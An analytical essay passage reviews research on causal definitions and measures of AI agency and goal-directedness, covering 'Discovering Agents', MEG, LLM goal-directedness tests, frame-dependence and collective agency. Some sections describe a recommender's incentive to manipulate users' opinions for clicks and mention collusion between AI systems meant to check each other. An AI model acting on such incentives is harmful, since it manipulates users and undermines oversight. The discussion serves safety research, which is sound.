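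A commenter on the forum post where Kenton and colleagues presented the paper asked how much computation the algorithms would need. Kenton said he hadn't considered it in great detail, but thought the runtime was $O(N^2)$, growing with the square of the number of variables. This is right for the number of pairs, but it leaves out the settings of the other variables, which multiply the work by up to 262,144 when there are 20 variables. He also pointed out that faster methods of causal discovery exist. These usually require extra assumptions, such as the absence of loops.

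Everitt answered the same question by saying that the work is valuable mainly for clarifying concepts, and that it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. Roman Leventov, the critic who thinks the paper strains the word "agent", objected that the paper repeatedly refers to "empirical data" and "real systems". Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. He said it does matter that the experiment could be run in principle, because this grounds people's thinking even if nobody runs it.

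Everitt's defence fits the way the paper uses the algorithms. In its examples, Kenton and colleagues work out by reasoning what the experiments would show, and that can be enough to correct a badly drawn diagram. The defence fits less well with the abstract, which describes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. Someone with an unfamiliar trained network can't work out the results by reasoning and would have to run the experiments.

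There seems to be no published case of anyone doing so. The most likely place to find one is *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised. Ånestrand models a learning process step by step, then derives a second model of the system after learning has settled, which is the stage at which Algorithm 1 would measure a policy. He applies this method to a program choosing among slot machines and to a reinforcement learner with two components, but only on paper, and leaves experiments to future work. He also observes that the same starting point can lead to different stable outcomes, perhaps with different numbers of agents, which would complicate any real test. "Discovering Agents", by contrast, assumes that its equations have a unique solution.

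### Scoring behaviour instead

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024), which shares two authors with "Discovering Agents", proposes a measure that is easier to compute. It describes the earlier algorithm as theoretical and not usable in practice. The new measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. It is high if assuming that a system pursues some utility predicts its behaviour much better than random guessing does.

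To compute it, first choose a utility $U$. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, find the most random policy that attains it. These policies represent agents that pursue $U$ with varying competence and about which one assumes nothing else. Then take the one that best predicts the observed policy $\pi$, and compare it with a uniform guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right],$$

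where $\pi'$ ranges over those most random policies and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at decision $D$. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of $-0.50$, against $-0.69$ for a coin flip, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, since its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese. If the utility is unknown, one takes the highest score over a whole class of utilities.

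MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they raised the share of a policy's moves that were random from 10% to 90%, MEG fell from 2.4 to 0.008 for the environment's actual reward, and from 26.1 to 0.09 when a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The optimal policy's MEG for the actual reward dropped from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies did well by luck.

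Computing MEG requires access to the environment, to see how other policies would do there, but unlike the adaptation test, it doesn't involve changing the environment to see whether the system reacts. If Mr Jones and a timer water the lawn at the same hours, they get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a high score in one environment may not carry over to another, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different places. They suggest that computing MEG under interventions might fix this, but leave it to future work. Doing so would bring MEG closer to the original definition.

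### Testing language models

MEG also mixes up effort and ability, since a system that tries hard and fails looks much like one that doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

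Here $R_\pi$ is the model's actual result, $R_{\pi_0}$ the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c}$ the result of a policy with the same abilities as the model. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tests involve three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, with an error of around 10% each time. With four blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 17 cm. A model that can measure accurately but builds towers averaging 16 cm would score 0.5. In the other tasks, the model has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. It either only names the division or builds the towers while random errors and Wikipedia passages interfere.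 The last task combines all of this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested each of a model's abilities separately, then ran 10,000 simulations of how well the model would do if it used those abilities fully. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

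The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. All eight models are old, so the method matters more than the ranking. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief may be pursuing brevity competently when it stops measuring. Nor does the score show whether a system passes the adaptation test. An agent that makes little effort can score low and still change its policy when its actions start to have different effects, and a system with a fixed routine can score 1 as long as the routine suits the task.

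### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse lives in a grid without cheese, so nothing it does affects whether it gets any. Its MEG for cheese is zero, which is also the highest score any behaviour could get there. They conclude that all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. This doesn't seem very damaging, since MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of evidence, and the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence either way.

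Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. A goal can always be specified more finely, and behaviour in a single environment fits many versions. But several of their questions describe experiments, such as replacing the cheese or delaying the meal, which are the kind of change the adaptation test requires. Interventions can rule out some candidate goals, though never all of them.

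Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each of which has to anticipate the other. Measures built for one agent don't cover this case, and the methods for solving such games need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Mechanised graphs can represent the situation because they allow loops between policies, but they don't reduce the computation needed to analyse it.

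Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that a goal has no unique signature inside a network, because different networks can implement it in different ways. But one kind of probe on artificial tasks is limited evidence for such a general conclusion.

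Reading a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while working on an input, has been more successful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. From its activations they decoded a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The map helps to distinguish a model that isn't pursuing the goal from one whose map puts the goal in the wrong place.

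One of Arghal and colleagues' behavioural tests comes close to the adaptation test. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did in every run. When they removed the door, so that the key no longer did anything, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. Its behaviour changed with the consequences of its actions, without retraining. It didn't adapt completely, as 75% of its remaining mistakes were moves towards the useless key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. But the model could see the whole grid, so the door can count as part of a mechanism or as something the model observes. This makes the result ambiguous in the same way as the case of the model that hears that its heater now cools.

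## How the choice of variables decides which agents are found

The modeller chooses whether a locked door belongs to a mechanism or to the model's observed variables, and also chooses all the variables from which Algorithm 1 starts. Kenton and colleagues work through several cases in which a different choice changes what counts as an agent, or what an agent seems to be trying to do. One case casts doubt on a safety claim that Everitt and others in the group made in 2021.

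### A recommender that learns from past clicks

If a system that recommends posts has the number of clicks as its utility, the graph has a path from the posts, through their influence on the user's opinions, to the clicks. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, meaning that the system could benefit from influencing them as a way to get more clicks. For example, it might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

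As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using predictions based on a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the utility. Without that path, the graphical test shows no incentive to change opinions.

Let $D$ be the recommended post, $H_2$ the user's opinions after seeing it and $U$ the predicted clicks. Unlike this diagram, the mechanised graph has an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, because training adapts the policy to whatever rule predicts the clicks. Whether there is also an arrow from $\tilde H_2$ to $\tilde U$ depends on how the engineers built the predictor. If they fitted it to past clicks, as is common, the arrow is present, because those clicks came from people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted.

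Suppose new users click on 30% of calm posts and 20% of heated ones, but after a week of heated posts they click on 50% of the heated ones. A predictor fitted to many such weeks will predict more clicks for heated posts, so the recommender will favour them. If heated posts did not change people's opinions, a predictor fitted the same way would predict more clicks for calm posts, and the recommender would favour those instead. The recommender's policy therefore adapts to how posts change opinions, along the hidden path $\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D$.

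Kenton and colleagues say this can be read as goal-directed influence on the user. That may be slightly too strong, since the recommender gains nothing from changing the opinions of the particular user it is serving. But it still picks posts that attract clicks by changing people's opinions, so the distinction may matter little to the user.

"Discovering Agents" concludes that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no non-decision mechanism has an incoming arrow. The paper considers this assumption reasonable in many cases, but it fails here because the mechanism for predicted clicks has an incoming arrow.

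Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that the 2021 paper probably meant a different way of obtaining the predictions. Everitt and colleagues had stated in their text that the predictor must estimate whether the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts. One could achieve this by training it on posts offered individually. In the example above, it would then predict 20% for heated posts and the recommender would choose calm ones, so the safety claim holds under its stated condition. But both kinds of predictor have the same diagram, so someone who sees only the diagram can't tell whether the condition is met.

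Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe the alternative in more detail. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as political opinions may be. Their method scores an action $a$ by the return it would bring with the delicate variables held at the values they would have had under some default action $\bar a$. This removes the incentive to control them, but the agent may still change them as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues say proving this is an open problem.

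Researchers still use the path test. *MONA* (2025) proposes training agents to look only one step ahead and to rely on an overseer's approval for anything further. It uses the test to prove that such an agent has an incentive to control the next state and the immediate rewards but not later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control later states too. If the overseer learned what to approve from the results of earlier actions, the mechanism for approval would depend on the mechanisms for later states, and Kenton and colleagues' condition would fail.

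### The actor and the critic

An actor-critic system is a common kind of reinforcement learner with two parts. The critic estimates the expected reward of every possible action, and the actor chooses an action. In the one-step version, the action $A$ affects a state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. If $Q$ is the critic's list of estimates, the actor's utility is the estimate for the action it takes, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is

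$$W = -(R - Y)^2,$$

which is highest when its estimate matches the reward.

Neither part maximises the reward, but the system as a whole seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this case in 2019 to question the reliability of incentive diagrams. Modelling the critic as the only agent and the actor as a chance variable seems reasonable, but it gives the wrong incentives for the system as a whole. In this model, the critic can affect its utility only through its estimate $Y$. Neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from its decision to its utility, so the test finds no incentive to influence them.

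The algorithms give a different graph. Suppose action 0 has an expected reward of 0.35 and action 1 has 0.65, the critic estimates both correctly, and the actor takes action 1. An experimenter then swaps the effects of the two actions on the state. If the critic's estimates are held fixed, the actor still takes action 1, because its utility depends only on those estimates. So no arrow runs from $\tilde S$ to the actor's policy. If the estimates can change, the critic would revise them, so an arrow runs from $\tilde S$ to the critic's policy, and another runs from the critic's policy to the actor's policy. Terminal edges connect $\tilde Y$ to $\tilde A$ and $\tilde W$ to $\tilde Q$. These form two separate groups, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents.

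Christiano's diagram thus has the same fault as the recommender's. It treats the action as a chance variable even though the action's mechanism has incoming arrows.

The two-agent graph is correct, but the incentive tests don't apply to it because they cover only one agent. One solution is to develop an incentive concept for several agents, which Kenton and colleagues say would have to capture the influence that the actor and critic exert jointly. Hammond and colleagues also name the extension to several agents as an important next step. Kenton and colleagues' other solution is to drop the critic's variables and the actor's utility, which leaves $A \to S \to R$. This graph has a single agent, with $A$ as its decision and $R$ as its utility, and the ordinary test finds an incentive to influence both the state and the reward. They present this graph as an accurate but less detailed description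 of the same system, but they don't prove that it is.

### A thermometer with missing parts

Dropping variables can also change which of the remaining ones count as decisions and utilities. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a blueprint determines what thermometer a factory builds, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the factory interpreted blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is therefore a decision and the correct reading a utility. Other modellers might leave one of them out:

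| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| Without the blueprint | – | decision | utility |
| Without the correct reading | decision | utility | – |

These results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism means something different when the blueprint is left out of the model. In the full model, the mechanism is the rule by which a blueprint becomes a thermometer. Without the blueprint, it is which thermometer gets built, and that does respond to a change of temperature scale. In general, if a utility is left out, the variables that directly affect it are labelled utilities instead, and if a decision is left out, the variables it directly affects are labelled decisions.

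All three models contain an agent. In the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Kenton said he expected that, more generally, merging variables might change the number of agents or the labels, but not whether there are any agents. He said he had no results on this, and it can't be true for every choice of variables. A model that contains only the thermometer has no other variable whose mechanism could affect it, so the algorithms would find no agent. "Discovering Agents" makes the more cautious claim that the level of detail may affect whether agents are discovered.

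### Is agency relative to a frame?

Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame, and accept that "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader claim, that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame. Fifteen of the sixteen authors work at Google DeepMind, and one of those, Jonathan Richens, also co-wrote "Discovering Agents". They take four properties that an agent needs according to a standard account and argue that each depends on a prior choice:

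- An agent has a boundary. But if someone is using a stick, one can draw the boundary around the person alone or around the person and the stick.
- It is the source of its actions. According to Abel and colleagues, whether a causal model shows this depends entirely on which variables it contains.
- It has goals. But one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having exactly that goal, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.
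- It adapts. But a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not if only a change of rule counts.

They mostly restate what Kenton and colleagues concede about the source of actions, and quote them on it. They add that one plausible choice of variables may reveal an agent when another doesn't, which goes further than the thermometer example. They give no case of this, but the thermostat is one. It is part of an agent if the model includes the people who designed it, and otherwise not.

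Abel and colleagues' argument about goals is weaker against the causal definition than against measures that use only observed behaviour. They note that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention", and the causal definition depends on interventions. For example, a broken thermostat wouldn't change its output if the heater started to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by this definition, whatever goal one attributes to it.

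Adaptation is a more serious problem, because the causal definition depends on it. If a language model is told that its heater now cools, whether its policy has changed depends on what the modeller counts as its policy. Kenton and colleagues require the modeller to decide this before running the algorithms.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues don't concede this, and they advise that a modeller should know how to measure and intervene on every variable, that a variable's values should cover all possibilities without overlapping, and that no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. This leaves many choices open, but once the modeller has chosen the variables, experiments determine the labels. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can still measure it objectively because they know how to convert it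 between frames. There are no such general rules for agency. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to future work.

So their paper shows that the question "is this an agent?" is incomplete until someone specifies the variables, but it doesn't refute the definition. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a similar concern about definitions that model agents from the outside, including this one, because their interpretation may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

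### Sorting the variables

Carey's objection on the forum was about dividing the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, which has to happen before any experiment. He thought the definition worked well once someone had made this division, but a physical system doesn't come with one. To make it, he argued, we need to know what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of the agent's influence on the world. It can only be a representation, he said, because an action can't cause itself by changing the policy that produces it. His examples were the reflex and the ant. He concluded that "we don't really have any full procedure" for identifying agents, and that the definition mainly makes clear how hard this is.

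Roman Leventov made a similar point in his longer reply to Kenton and colleagues, which shows that two people can draw different graphs of the same system before running any experiment. In the recommender's graph, the model of the user's original opinions appears as an object-level variable, but he thinks it is a mechanism that the system learns from data. He also drew the actor-critic system differently, with the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism for the actor's choice, and so found one agent instead of the paper's two.

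Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on a division of the variables. But he thought the paper should have put more emphasis on Appendix B, which shows how to get a natural division from the object-level variables of a repeated game. This is the derivation with the slot machines. Suppose machine A pays out 30% of the time and machine B 60%. A program picks its first machine at random, stays with it if it pays and switches if it doesn't. The probability that it plays B in the second round is

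$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.65,$$

where the first term is for starting on B and winning, and the second for starting on A and losing. If an experimenter swaps the payout rates in both rounds, the probability falls to $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.35$.

Dropping the first round's choice and payout removes the arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms, which Algorithm 1 forbids, and leaves the direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy. This arrow is a terminal edge, because if both machines paid out equally often, the program would play B half the time whatever the payout rate. So the choice of machine is a decision and the payout is a utility. The policy is whatever carries over from earlier rounds and determines the next choice, so nobody had to decide in advance what counts as one.

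However, someone still has to decide what counts as a round. Suppose the program plays sessions of 100 pulls and keeps no memory between them. If each pull is a round, the program adapts to the payouts and is an agent. If each session is a round, it follows the same policy in every round, "stay after a win, switch after a loss", so it isn't an agent. Appendix B also doesn't help with a decision that someone makes only once. It doesn't answer Carey's question about representations either, although the definition may not need an answer, because it concerns only behaviour. Elsewhere in the thread, Everitt accepted that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment.

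### When several agents make up one

Kenton and colleagues offered the one-agent graph of the actor-critic system without a test for when such a simplification is correct. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply one. They start with a detailed model and a simpler one, a map $\tau$ that translates the detailed model's values into the simpler model's, and a map $\omega$ that does the same for interventions on mechanisms. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if

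$$P_{\text{detailed}}(\tau(V) \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde y)) = P_{\text{simple}}(V^* \mid \mathrm{do}(\omega(\tilde y)))$$

for every intervention $\tilde y$ that $\omega$ can translate. In other words, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening.

In their framework, an agent is a mechanism that always responds rationally to some utility function. By this definition alone, everything is an agent, because any behaviour is optimal if the utility is constant. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change to the other mechanisms changes how it behaves given what it observes. This condition excludes the rock but not the marble on the tilting board, which changes direction when the cheese moves, whereas Kenton and colleagues' cutting test does exclude the marble.

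For the actor-critic system, Jørgensen and colleagues assume two actions and two states. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ the probabilities of reward in the two states. An accurate critic estimates

$$Q(a) = s_a r_1 + (1 - s_a) r_0,$$

and the actor takes the action with the higher estimate. But $Q(a)$ is also the expected reward of action $a$, so a single agent that maximises reward would make the same choice for all values of $s$ and $r$. This proves that the one-agent graph is a valid abstraction, and so justifies the incentive that Kenton and colleagues found with it. The proof relies on a critic that is always right. While a real critic is still learning, the one-agent graph would be only approximately correct, and it can't represent an experiment that tampers with the critic.

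Two agents that share a goal can't always be modelled as one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing 0 is stable, because neither gains by switching alone, but a single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The one-agent model is therefore not a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Algorithm 2, by contrast, merges any agents that share a utility, as it did with the human and the robot in the assistance game.

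Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that agency can't emerge at a higher level under certain conditions. If the mechanisms that make up a higher-level variable never respond to anything, that variable isn't a non-trivial agent. This holds as long as every intervention in the simpler model has a counterpart in the detailed one and the simplification doesn't merge different inputs to the variable. The last condition is necessary because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look adaptive. A sprinkler with a rain sensor always follows the same rule, but in a model that doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones, it seems to change its policy when the climate gets drier. Jørgensen and colleagues hope such results could help rule out collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. This result would help little, since it covers only groups whose parts don't adapt, and AI agents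 usually do.

Finally, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to see whether one can treat a country as an agent. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighs a private benefit from national pollution against the harm from the world total. The interventions reduce citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. In the simpler model, country $c$ has a utility of the same form as a citizen's and pollutes

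$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c} Q_W,$$

where $Q_W$ is the world total and $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ are the country's preferences. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how interventions on citizens change these preferences, and Jørgensen and colleagues tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention. Errors are mean absolute errors, added up over the five countries:

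| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and each country chooses what maximizes its citizens' total utility. That total has the same form as an individual citizen's utility, so the country is exactly an agent in this model, and the low error mainly confirms that the method works. The result for median voting is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed in advance. But the baseline ignores the interventions, so beating it doesn't show that treating countries as agents predicts pollution better than other ways of using the interventions.

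The random dictator is a citizen drawn by lot, whose preferences become the country's. After each draw, the country consistently pursues that citizen's goal. The model does 9.3% worse than the baseline because it has no information about which citizen was drawn, so its poor result doesn't mean that the country lacks a goal.
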